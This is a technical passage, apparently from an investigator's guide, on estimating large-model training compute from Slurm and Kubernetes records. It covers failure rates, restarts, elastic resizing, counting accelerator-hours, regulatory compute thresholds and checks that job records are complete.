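A related measure, the effective training time ratio (ETTR), is the share of a run's available time in which training made lasting progress. Its short formula assumes that the job hardly ever waits in the queue. Let R be the productive time and S the total time the job held its nodes. The program saves a checkpoint after every interval d of productive time, each save takes time w, and restarting after a failure takes time u.

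Saving checkpoints adds R × w/d to the total. There are N × r × S failures, and each costs the start-up time u plus the work since the last checkpoint, which on average is half an interval. So

S = R(1 + w/d) + N × r × S × (u + d/2),

and solving for R/S gives

ETTR = R/S = [1 − N × r × (u + d/2)] / (1 + w/d).

If checkpoints are frequent, the program spends more time saving them. If they are rare, it loses more work in each failure. The best interval is approximately

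d = √(2w / (N × r)),

a result that Young published in 1974 and Daly refined in 2006.

For 16,384 GPUs at the RSC-1 rate, the MTTF is 108 minutes. Suppose that saving a checkpoint and restarting the program each take five minutes. The best interval is √(2 × 5 × 108), or about 33 minutes. Each failure then costs 5 + 16.4 = 21.4 minutes, and

ETTR = (1 − 21.4/108) / (1 + 5/33) = 0.70.

The table compares this result with a more reliable cluster and with faster checkpoints, keeping the restart time at five minutes.

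| Failures per thousand node-days | Time to save a checkpoint | Best interval | ETTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 5 minutes | 33 minutes | 0.70 |
| 2.34 | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 0.82 |
| 6.50 | 10 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.90 |

In the first row, 30% of the accelerator-hours contribute nothing to the finished model. The formula is accurate only when the time lost to each failure is much shorter than the MTTF. Kokolis and colleagues found that it matched simulations to within about 5%, even for jobs of around 8,000 GPUs. The first row describes a larger job, so its estimate is less certain.

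Slurm doesn't record these checkpoint and restart times, and Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable way to track them either. They assumed that each save and each restart took five minutes and that the interval between saves was optimal, and estimated an ETTR of around 0.9 for high-priority runs of at least two days on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. If someone presents an ETTR based only on scheduler records, the investigator should ask which values they assumed.

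### The logs of Llama 3 and OPT-175B

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known interruption log. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 language model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The training job stopped 466 times over 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades or changes to the training data, and 419 were unexpected.

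Unexpected interruptions came once every 3.1 hours on average, or 3.8 per thousand node-days if the run used 2,048 nodes throughout. That rate is between those of Meta's two research clusters, at which the run would have had about 260 and 720 interruptions. The comparison is not exact. Software bugs caused 54 of the 419 interruptions, and without them the rate is 3.3. Meta also trained the model on 8,192 GPUs for a time, and if any of the 54 days were at that smaller size, the true rate was higher.

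The log also contains a small error. The report attributes 148 interruptions, or 30.1%, to faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35% of 419. The counts for all causes add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. If so, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64% of unexpected interruptions, not the reported 58.7%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network faults, repeats the 30.1% figure.

Meta scheduled the run with MAST, its own scheduler, so Slurm's job states do not apply. The log counts training interruptions but does not give the number of job records they produced. Automation handled almost all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant intervention by engineers. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The formula above gives a similar result if checkpoints take seconds to save.

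An earlier Meta run recovered much less smoothly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 A100 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers removed more than 100 nodes. Zhang and colleagues estimate more than 70 automatic restarts as well.

The estimate of automatic restarts is less certain than the count of manual restarts. It is the number of nodes removed minus the number of manual restarts, which assumes that each restart removed one node. But engineers tested the nodes during every manual restart and may have removed several at once, in which case there were fewer automatic restarts. The manual restarts alone give 4.7 failures per thousand node-days, and adding the estimated automatic restarts raises the rate to about 14.

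Failures were also spread unevenly over the two months, so a short extract from a run's records can give a misleading rate. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training methods, cites Meta's records of more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period, or about 23 per thousand node-days.

Meta also published the engineers' logbook. Lockwood's *opt 175b*, a page on his personal website, describes it as 114 pages long, covering 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. He concludes from its terminology that the machines belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud. He estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the time, by dividing the total computation by the reported training speed and comparing the result with the elapsed time. This provides a check that does not depend on scheduler records. Zhang and colleagues do not name the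 scheduler in their account of the training.

Engineers restarted OPT-175B after failures and also when training became unstable. To deal with instability, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of a research cluster called Acme, lists three reasons to restart a job: an error in the job, unstable training, and a stuck program. In Slurm, an engineer's decision to go back would probably appear as a CANCELLED job followed by a new one, which would repeat work the old one had already done.

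### Why attempts can outnumber failures

A count of attempts can be misleading, as a recent log from South Korea shows. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model, between August and December 2025. Lablup supplied the scheduling software for the cluster, which had 63 nodes with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. The training job needed 60 nodes at once, leaving three spares.

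The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per thousand node-days. But the logs contain 224 multi-node sessions over 73 days, most of them attempts to start or continue training. For a 60-node job, that is 51 sessions per thousand node-days, about ten times the failure rate.

Most of the extra sessions never did any training. Of the 104 sessions that people started by hand, only 13 reached the training stage. The software also retried failed sessions automatically in 12 series, only four of which succeeded. One series failed 30 times in a row after more than 25 hours of successful training. Restarting could not fix most of these problems, which were in the software or the network. On other occasions, replacement hardware had no valid licence, so fewer than 60 nodes were available and every retry failed.

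An investigator needs to treat short attempts separately before comparing a record with an expected failure rate. The gaps between attempts can help distinguish automatic retries from manual restarts. At the Korean cluster, half of the automatic retries came 10 to 11 minutes after the previous session. Manual restarts had a median gap of two minutes, but the gap could be as long as seven hours. Very regular gaps therefore suggest that a program was restarting the job.

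Failures also tend to recur on the same nodes. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" nodes that kept causing job failures even though they passed the usual checks. After Meta began removing such nodes, the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. If the same name keeps appearing in FailedNode, the job's failures may depend more on one bad machine than on the number of nodes.

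After a failure, engineers often exclude a suspect node from their next job. In Slurm, they can do this with the `--exclude` option, which may appear in SubmitLine. If the list of excluded nodes grows from one job to the next, it helps show that the jobs belong to the same run, unless the whole team shares one list.

Operators of the Korean cluster used another method, starting single-node sessions on suspect nodes so that the scheduler could not give those nodes to the training job. One node spent 793 hours in such sessions while the main job ran elsewhere. The main purpose of these sessions was to keep the node out of use, but in an export they could look like a month-long experiment on eight accelerators.

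The table lists the published rates. It includes the 22-day run from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, again assuming eight GPUs per node.

| Run or cluster | What was counted | Per thousand node-days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-2 | Hardware failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | 419 unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
| Solar Open | 17 failures | 4.9 |
| Beam | 103 recoveries | about 6 |
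| Meta RSC-1 | Hardware failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 6.5 |
| OPT-175B | 35 manual restarts, or about 105 with the estimated automatic ones | 4.7 to 14 |

The sources use slightly different counts, so the order of the rows means little. But five per thousand is a sensible first guess for all of them, even though they cover several generations of hardware and runs of 60 to 2,048 nodes. The 512-node run of 21 days would have about 25 interruptions at the lowest rate in the table and about 150 at the highest.

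### Why failures indicate size and not training

The MTTF formula depends only on the number of nodes and their failure rate, so it applies to any program that stops when one of its nodes fails. Young's and Daly's work on checkpoint intervals came before large AI training runs and was about long computations in general. A climate simulation on 512 nodes could leave the same series of NODE_FAIL rows and restarts as a language model training run.

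Frequent interruptions show that the nodes depended on one another. At the RSC-1 rate, about 13 of 2,048 nodes fail each day. If all 2,048 run one synchronous program, the whole job stops about 13 times that day. If each node runs its own experiment, about 13 experiments stop, using 104 accelerators in total, and the other 2,035 continue. If the nodes serve a website, Kubernetes replaces the lost pods while the remaining nodes keep serving users.

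A job's length also affects how likely it is to fail. The study of the Acme cluster found that jobs evaluating finished models rarely had errors, while failures were more common in pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model. The study suggests this is because evaluation jobs are short and put less stress on the GPUs and the links between them. Both a large evaluation job and the first few hours of a training run might therefore pass without interruption.

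The failure rate might carry a little information about the type of work. RSC-1 failed more often than RSC-2, and operators replaced its GPUs about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1 failed more often because its jobs put more strain on the GPUs. But its failure rate also changed sevenfold within a year, partly because of a driver bug and faulty network links. An investigator could not use the failure rate to distinguish training from another demanding program.

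### Restarts that the scheduler does not record

Some training systems recover from failures without ending the job. With these in-job restarts, the scheduler's record can show one long, uninterrupted attempt even if training stopped dozens of times.

On a typical system, a supervisor program on each node starts the training processes and monitors them. If one process crashes, the supervisors stop all the others and start a new set of processes, which reconnect to one another, load the latest checkpoint and resume training. Slurm records only that the job's script is still running on the same nodes.

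This is enough when the program has crashed but the node still works. If a node has failed, the job needs another one, unless the program can continue with fewer accelerators. An engineer can prepare for this by requesting spare nodes. A job might hold 132 nodes and train on 128 of them, with Slurm set to keep the allocation if a node fails. The supervisors then replace the failed node with a spare. The job's row still has one start time, one end time and 132 nodes, and it does not show which 128 were training at any moment.

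*MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, distinguishes three levels of recovery: restarting only the affected processes, replacing only the faulty pod, and rescheduling the whole job. The table shows what each would normally leave in the records.

| What the system restarts | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Processes on the same nodes | No change in the job's row | Higher restart counts if containers restarted; otherwise nothing |
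| Processes, with one node replaced | No change in the job's row if a spare was in the allocation; a node event for the failed node | One new pod, usually on a different node |
| The whole job | A new attempt, or a new job if someone resubmits it | A full set of new pods |

Spare nodes outside the allocation leave a clearer record. The developers of K2, an open language model with 65 billion parameters, trained it on 60 nodes and kept four more in reserve. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), they had hardware problems almost every week. Each time a node failed, they replaced it with one from the reserve and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint. In Slurm, such a restart would produce a new attempt or job whose NodeList differs from the previous one by a single name. Two unrelated jobs on a busy shared cluster would seldom receive 59 of the same 60 nodes, so this overlap is good evidence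 that both belong to the same training run, though it proves very little on a cluster with only 64 nodes.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training the Salamandra language models on a Slurm cluster, where someone had to submit a new job by hand whenever an error interrupted training. Later, when the cluster opened to other users, each new job also had to wait for enough free nodes. A fault that leaves no trace in the job records of a system with in-job restarts can therefore produce a new job ID and a long gap in the records of a system like this one.

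ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has reported some of the largest examples of fast recovery. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* summarises two of its systems. A run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs using MegaScale, described in 2024, recovered from failures over 100 times. ByteRobust, described in 2025, reached an ETTR of 97% over three months of training on 9,600 GPUs.

An ETTR that high leaves very little time for each recovery. At five failures per thousand node-days, the 1,200 nodes would have failed about 540 times in 90 days. A 3% loss over that period is about 65 hours, or seven minutes per failure, including repeated work. The median recovery in the Beam run took longer than that, even without the repeated work. ByteRobust must therefore have had fewer failures than this estimate or recovered faster than the Beam run. Definitions of ETTR also vary. Kokolis and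 colleagues include queue time but point out that others do not.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* adds that ByteRobust detected 38,236 explicit failures in the same period. They cannot all belong to the 9,600-GPU run, because that would mean a failure every three and a half minutes. The figure probably covers many jobs, so it is not a sound basis for calculating the failure rate of any one of them.

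### Interpreting a long, quiet job

A record with no failures is more surprising for a larger job. At five failures per thousand node-days, a 128-node job would average 4.5 failures a week and have about a 1% chance of none. At the RSC-2 rate, that chance is about 12%, so a job of this size could run for a week without interruption on a reliable cluster. A 2,048-node job would average more than 30 failures a week even at the RSC-2 rate. If its record shows none, either the program restarted inside the job, the export is missing attempts, or the nodes were not all working on one synchronous program.

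The investigator can start by checking the node events for a node in the job's NodeList that went down while the job stayed in the state RUNNING. This suggests an in-job restart or a program that can continue with fewer nodes, but it could also mean that the nodes were doing independent work. The training log can show which happened, because the step number usually jumps back to an earlier value after a restart from a checkpoint.

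If the training log is missing, storage measurements may show the restarts. Lablup found that its 60 training nodes together read up to about 230 gigabytes per second from storage at the start of a session, as they loaded the checkpoint and training data. After that, they read almost nothing. During the main phase of training, they wrote a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. A similar burst of reading in the middle of a job that had been reading little, with most GPUs idle, would suggest that the program had restarted. The investigator would need measurements from every node at short intervals, and a program that keeps recent checkpoints in memory might restart without such a burst.

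Training can also slow down or stop without a failure or restart appearing in the record. If a program hangs without exiting, Slurm keeps the job's state as RUNNING until someone notices or the job reaches its time limit. A slow node is less obvious, but it delays the whole job because every other node has to wait for it at each step. Operators of the Korean cluster did not measure the time per step and found slow nodes only when they compared the speed of different sessions. In both cases, the accelerator-hours in the job record are correct, but less training took place than they suggest.

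## Jobs that change size, and counting accelerator-hours

The runs described so far kept the same number of accelerators throughout each attempt. Some training systems can lose several hundred accelerators, continue with the rest and add replacements later, which engineers call elastic resizing. Multiplying such a job's largest size by its duration overstates its accelerator-hours, so an investigator has to calculate them separately for each period at a given size and add the results.

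### How training continues with fewer accelerators

Suppose a run uses 4,096 GPUs in 16 groups of 256. Each group holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its GPUs, and works on its own share of the data. If one GPU fails, its group loses part of its copy and has to stop. The other 15 groups still have complete copies, so they can average 15 gradients instead of 16 and continue on 3,840 GPUs. Such jobs grow and shrink by whole groups, so a node count that always changes by the same number, here 32, suggests elastic training.

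Standard communication software fixes the list of participants when the program starts, which makes it difficult to change a job's size during a run. An elastic program has to remove a failed group from the list while the other groups keep their state in memory. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a coordinator that finds the affected group and instructs the rest to continue without it.

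The program must also either redistribute the missing group's share of the data or run with a smaller batch. Suppose the 16 groups process a batch of 1,680 text sequences in each step, or 105 per group. After one group leaves, the program can give each of the other 15 groups 112 sequences, which keeps the batch the same size but makes each step take longer. Or it can leave each share at 105, so that a step covers only 1,575 sequences until the group returns.

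Amazon's cloud service, AWS, says it keeps the batch size constant and adapts the learning rate. If the batch does not divide evenly, some accelerators take more training examples than others. In an example from AWS's *Using elastic training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, 24 accelerators share a batch of 128, with 16 taking five training examples each and eight taking six.

Meta's system lets the batch shrink when a group of GPUs fails. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the failed group later resumes its own data where it stopped, so the run neither skips nor repeats any. The returning group copies the current model from a healthy group while the others train the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, and afterwards all the groups have the same model again. During that step, the returning GPUs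 are allocated and busy but add nothing to the training.

Engineers might avoid elastic resizing if it damaged the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested for such damage on 256 GPUs by repeatedly removing groups of them during training. The loss (a measure of the model's errors) fluctuated for a while after each removal, but the final results were indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. The test models had only 3 billion active parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold at full scale.

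### Evidence from large runs

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report by Google's Gemini Team, describes the clearest published case of elastic resizing in production. Google trained on several blocks of 8,960 TPU chips in multiple data centers. (Google calls these blocks pods, but they are unrelated to Kubernetes pods.) Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected slice, a smaller set of chips, and continued with the others. This delayed training by tens of seconds, while waiting for healthy machines would have taken at least ten minutes. Training ran at about 97% of its normal speed while the slice recovered.

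Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to resizing, and the other half to rare cases when resizing failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or steps that engineers rolled back while debugging the model. So about 89% of the time (0.934 × 0.955) went into new steps that the engineers kept. To convert these percentages into accelerator-hours, an outsider would also need the total number of chips and the length of the run.

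Meta has tested elastic resizing on more GPUs, but only briefly. Salpekar and colleagues ran 98,304 H100 GPUs as 12 groups of 8,192, spread over four data center buildings. They stopped one group on purpose, and the other 11 continued at the same speed per GPU, about 450 trillion operations per second. The stopped group later rejoined. They could run the test only once because it needed so many machines.

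They estimate that at 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs stop for ten minutes each time, only 44% of the time is effective. With elastic resizing, they calculate 80%, from a three-minute stop followed by seven minutes with 11 of the 12 groups. (Their printed formula has 11/18 where it needs 11/12, but the result is right.)

The 80% figure is probably optimistic for the system as tested. The job stalled for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, a total of 4 minutes 40 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues had since fixed two causes of delay, which should cut the total to about three minutes, but they had not repeated the test.

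The estimated failure rate matters even more. A Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. The table applies the same method to both rates.

| Time between failures | What happens after a failure | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | All groups stop for 10 minutes | 44% |
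| 18 minutes | All groups stop for 4 minutes 40 seconds, as measured | 72% |
| 18 minutes | All groups stop for 3 minutes, as expected after the fixes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | All groups stop for 10 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | All groups stop for 3 minutes | 93% |

Cloud customers can also use elastic training. Amazon launched it for its HyperPod service in December 2025, and AWS's *Introducing elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) advertises that a job can start with minimal resources and grow as more become available. Google Cloud's *Resilient training with Pathways* describes elastic training as protection against unplanned hardware failures, but users have to write recovery code for their own model. Huawei's *Elastic Training* describes Kubernetes software that removes some nodes from a job when no spare is available and restores the job's original size later.

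These pages show that the feature exists, but not that anyone has used it for a frontier model. Amazon's 46 ready-made elastic configurations are for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and one of its sample files allows at most 16 nodes. A job that uses "elastic training" also may not change size, because Google Cloud applies the term both to shrinking a job and to replacing failed machines from spare capacity.

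### What the schedulers record

In Slurm, a user can shrink a running job with `scontrol update`, giving either a new node count or the names of the nodes to keep. Slurm's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Slurm then writes a new accounting record, as if someone had resubmitted and restarted the job at the new size. The old record keeps the state RESIZING. A RESIZING row followed immediately by a row with the same job ID and OriginalSLUID but fewer nodes therefore shows a change of size, not a failure.

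Slurm's page describes shrinking a running job but not enlarging one. If a lost group returns, the engineer may have to run it as a separate job alongside the first, or stop the run and resubmit it at full size. Some engineers might avoid the problem by submitting every group as its own job from the start. The 4,096-GPU run would then appear as 16 simultaneous jobs of 32 nodes each, and losing a group would end only one of them. An investigator who looked only for jobs of 100 nodes or more would miss the whole run.

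In Kubernetes, the number of running pods changes. On Amazon's service, an elastic job grows in these steps, according to AWS:

1. The program that manages the job creates an additional Kueue Workload for the new size.
2. Kueue admits the Workload when the resources are available.
3. The managing program creates the extra pods.
4. When the new pods are ready, the training program saves a checkpoint and exits.
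5. The managing program restarts training at the new size.

The records should therefore show new pods and then a restart of the whole training program. In Meta's design, by contrast, the healthy groups never exit, so the records would show no restart of their pods or processes.

One elastic job can have several active Workloads, so adding up their resources may count the same accelerators more than once. When a higher-priority job needs the machines, the managing program deletes the affected pods and their Workload. An export made at the end of the run may then contain only the pods that still existed on the last day, so the audit log and stored metrics are better sources.

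The specification of an Amazon elastic job gives only a minimum and a maximum number of replicas, and the actual number can be anywhere between them. The managing program keeps requesting more replicas until it reaches the maximum. If the cluster does not use Kueue, the program creates the extra pods immediately, and they stay Pending until nodes become free. Pending pods hold no accelerators, so the accelerator count should include only pods that the scheduler has assigned to nodes.

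The native Kubernetes objects have similar limits. Lowering minCount from 512 to 480 lets the job continue with fewer pods, according to Kubernetes, but does not prove that any pods left. If each group of accelerators has its own PodGroup, removing a group can also remove the evidence, because Kubernetes automatically deletes the PodGroup along with its replica.

A demonstration by Google shows that a partial failure may leave little evidence in the scheduler's records. Engineers trained a small model on 48 TPU chips in three slices and killed one of the 12 worker pods. The program waited for a replacement so that it had all three slices again, loaded a checkpoint and resumed after about 1 minute 50 seconds. The JobSet's restart count was still zero. In another mode, the same software continues on the two healthy slices, or 32 chips, and adds the third when it is ready.

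Sometimes resizing leaves no trace in the scheduler's records. If a job holds 512 eight-GPU nodes and the program stops using 32 of them, the allocation is still 512 nodes. The training log or GPU measurements may show the change, but the count of allocated accelerator-hours still includes all 4,096 GPUs because the job still held them.

### The counting rule

To count accelerator-hours, divide the run into segments during which the number of allocated accelerators stays the same. Multiply the number of accelerators in each segment by its length in hours, then add the results:

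H = n₁ × t₁ + n₂ × t₂ + … + nₖ × tₖ,

where n is the number of accelerators and t is the length of the segment.

Suppose the 4,096-GPU run loses one group after 15 hours and another six hours later, and the engineer shrinks the Slurm job each time. The table shows the job's three records for that day. Slurm's ElapsedRaw field gives the time each record covers, in seconds.

| Start | State | Nodes | GPUs | ElapsedRaw | GPU-hours |
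|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | RESIZING | 512 | 4,096 | 54,000 | 61,440 |
| 15:00 | RESIZING | 480 | 3,840 | 21,600 | 23,040 |
| 21:00 | COMPLETED | 448 | 3,584 | 10,800 | 10,752 |
| Total | | | | 86,400 | 95,232 |

Using the starting size for all 24 hours would give 98,304 GPU-hours, which is 3% too high, and using the final size would give 86,016, which is 10% too low. Keeping only the COMPLETED row would be the worst mistake, because it would discard 89% of the total.

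The same rule works for a run that restarts at an unchanged size. The sixteen-day run ran on 1,024 accelerators for a total of 340 hours 50 minutes, or about 349,000 accelerator-hours. The gaps between attempts do not count because Slurm had released the nodes, but a provider's bill would include those gaps.

Spare nodes inside the allocation count toward the job's accelerator-hours. With eight accelerators per node, a job that holds 132 nodes and trains on 128 uses 1,056 accelerator-hours every hour, but only 1,024 of them can contribute to training. An investigator who knows about the spares can report both figures.

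In Kubernetes, counting each pod separately is often easier, multiplying its accelerators by the time it held its node. If the only source is a metric stored every 30 seconds, the time of each change is uncertain by up to 30 seconds. For a group of 256 GPUs, the error is up to about two GPU-hours per change, which is too small to matter in a large run.

### From accelerator-hours to computation

Legal thresholds refer to operations, so the investigator has to convert the hours. The formula for billing records also works with accelerator-hours:

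C = H × 3,600 × P × u.

As before, P is one accelerator's peak speed and u is the utilisation. If the run used more than one type of chip, each type needs its own calculation.

For an H100 performing the 16-bit calculations common in training, P is 989 trillion. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one GPU-hour gives

3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The example day therefore comes to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. At that pace, the run would need about 74 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about two years to reach 10²⁶.

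| H100 utilisation | GPU-hours for 10²⁵ operations | GPU-hours for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 million | 94 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 70 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 56 million |
| 100% | 2.8 million | 28 million |

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 130 million GPU-hours. This is nearly twice the 70 million in the table because they use a lower utilisation and a lower peak speed. Estimates of training computation should therefore include the utilisation and peak speed used.

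Manufacturers' specifications are a common source of error. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for 16-bit work on the H100, but it applies only when the program can skip certain zeros, which large training runs generally do not do. Lower-precision 8-bit calculations can double the peak without skipping zeros, to 1,979 trillion operations per second, and some developers use them for part of their training. The scheduler does not record which number format a program used.

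### Checking the method on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama 3 report, to test the method. The model card lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the estimate is about 16% too high.

Meta's figure matches a calculation that does not use hours at all. Training a language model of this type takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives

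6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Dividing this by what the GPUs could have done at full speed gives an average utilisation of 35%. Meta reported 38% to 43% while the training program was running. Restarts and repeated work could explain part of the difference, and the hours on the model card may include work after the main training phase. An investigator with only scheduler records should therefore expect the average over all allocated hours to be lower than the utilisation a developer reports.

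The model card's 30.84 million GPU-hours are also consistent with Meta's interruption log, which cannot cover all of them. On 16,384 GPUs, those hours would take about 78 days, while the log covers 54 days and at most 21 million GPU-hours.

### Which laws use these thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. An investigator may therefore need a running total by date as well as a final figure.

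California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, as did the general reporting requirement in the revoked Executive Order 14110. Some of California's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and an investigator has to establish revenue from other records.

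Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold and below the American one, and the estimate from GPU-hours gives the same result. A run estimated at 9 × 10²⁵ would be much harder to classify, because a 16% error could mean its true total is above the American threshold.

### Why allocated hours give only an upper bound

Accelerator-hours include the time a job spends loading data, waiting for a failed group, repeating lost steps or hanging, because the job still holds its accelerators. At the speed in Meta's test, 10²⁶ operations would take 62 million GPU-hours if nothing went wrong. The run would need 77 million with 80% effective training time and 140 million with 44%. Two developers could therefore do the same amount of training and record accelerator-hour totals that differ almost twofold.

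The H100s in Meta's test reached about 45% utilisation, so an estimate at 40% is not an upper bound. A strict bound assumes 100% utilisation and the fastest number format the developer could have used. On that basis, fewer than 14 million H100-hours cannot produce 10²⁶ operations, even with 8-bit calculations. For the sixteen-day run, this raises the earlier limit of 9 × 10²³ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁴, which is still only a quarter of the EU threshold.

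For larger runs, the strict bound is often too loose to show whether a run crossed a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million hours would allow 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in the 16-bit format, just above the American threshold of 10²⁶. Reaching that threshold in 16-bit would have required 91% utilisation, more than twice what Meta reported. An investigator can reasonably conclude that the run stayed below the threshold, but the conclusion depends on evidence about utilisation as well as on the hours.

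The bound also covers only the jobs included in the total. California's law counts the computation from the original training run together with that from later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. If a developer used 65 million H100-hours for the original run and another 10 million for later training, each at 40% utilisation, the total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶, although neither part would reach 10²⁶ by itself.

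## Checking that the records are complete

The limits calculated in the previous section cover only the jobs in an export. Before using those limits to rule out a large run, an investigator has to check that no jobs are missing. One way is to account for every node-hour (one node for one hour) on the cluster.

### Accounting for every node-hour

At any moment, a node is running a job, idle, reserved or out of service. Over any period, therefore,

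total node-hours = allocated + idle + reserved + out of service.

"Reserved" here means nodes that an administrator has set aside and no job is using. Each node-hour belongs in only one category. If a node fails while its job keeps the allocation, the investigator can count the node as allocated, but must do the same for every such node.

Suppose a cluster has 2,000 nodes with eight H100s each, and the period is 720 hours (30 days).

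| Category | Source | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated | Job rows, including every attempt | 1,130,000 |
| Idle | Stored GPU measurements | 60,000 |
| Reserved and unused | Reservation records | 30,000 |
| Out of service | Node events | 80,000 |
| Total explained | | 1,300,000 |
| Unexplained | | 140,000 |
| Total | Hardware inventory: 2,000 nodes × 720 hours | 1,440,000 |

The gap is 140,000 node-hours, or 1.12 million GPU-hours. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Even at full utilisation in the 8-bit format, the total would be only 8 × 10²⁴. The missing hours are therefore too few for a whole 10²⁵-operation run, but they could include part of one that continued in another month or on another cluster.

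The investigator should also find out which nodes and times the gap covers. Records could be missing for 194 nodes for the whole month, perhaps because a different scheduler managed them, or for all 2,000 nodes for 70 hours, which would suggest that the database had stopped receiving records. Calculating the gap for each node and each day distinguishes these cases. It also keeps errors from cancelling out in the total, where a job recorded as too long on some nodes can offset a missing job on others.

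### Why Slurm's own report always balances

Slurm's `sreport cluster utilization` command prints a similar breakdown. In *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, Nielsen (2021) posted one day's figures from his cluster. Processor time was 98.22% allocated, 0.11% down and 1.67% reserved, which adds up to 100%.

The percentages can add up to 100% even when job records are missing. Slurm calculates them from the jobs and reservations in its database, and SchedMD's *sreport* defines idle time as the time left over from the other categories. A missing job's hours will therefore probably appear as idle time.

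The investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the nodes recorded as idle were in fact idle. Without it, the 60,000 idle node-hours in the example also count as unexplained, and the gap grows to 1.6 million GPU-hours. The strict upper bound, which assumes full utilisation that no real training program would reach, then rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and no longer rules out a 10²⁵ run.

Some of the report's column names are misleading. "Planned", which older versions call "Reserved", is time when nodes stood empty while waiting jobs could not start, for example because a job needed 128 nodes and only 120 were free. It does not refer to reservations, most of which count as "Allocated" even if no job is using them.

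The investigator can use the UnusedWall field in Slurm's reservation records to separate unused reserved time from time used by jobs. If jobs use half of a 100-node reservation for all of its 48 hours, UnusedWall is 24 hours, or 2,400 unused node-hours.

Slurm's report counts processors unless the operator asks for GPUs. It covers only the nodes that Slurm managed, and only while they were in the cluster, so the total for the reconciliation should come from the hardware inventory.

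### Ordinary causes of gaps

A gap that ends exactly at the database's age limit for jobs probably comes from routine purging of old records. Usage totals have a separate age limit, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, and may remain after the job records are deleted. If the stored totals for March show 9 million GPU-hours and the remaining job records add up to 7 million, the difference, after subtracting unused reservations, probably comes from deleted jobs. Slurm does not archive purged records by default. If an administrator turns archiving on without choosing a directory, the files go to `/tmp`, which many Linux systems clear when they restart.

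**Records that never reached the database.** Nicole (2024), in *Jobs not writing to the database*, asked SchedMD for help on behalf of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Two of its six clusters had repeatedly stopped sending job records to a shared database. The schedulers kept working, so staff sometimes took days to notice, and they lost three days of job information in one failure. In a later case, a text log showed that a job had completed after running for 12 hours, but `sacct` had no record of it.

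When Slurm's controller cannot reach the database, it holds records in a queue and, by default, discards some if the queue fills up. Nicole found an empty queue and no related errors in the logs, so a full queue probably does not explain Sandia's losses. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes a separate plugin that can write each job's name, user, nodes, times and exit status to a text file. If the operator has used this plugin, the investigator can compare that file with the database.

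The Sandia case also included a requeued job whose earlier attempt had disappeared from the database. SchedMD's Ben Roberts said that the database has stored restart counts only since version 24.11, so readers cannot use the Restarts field to detect such a loss on clusters running earlier versions.

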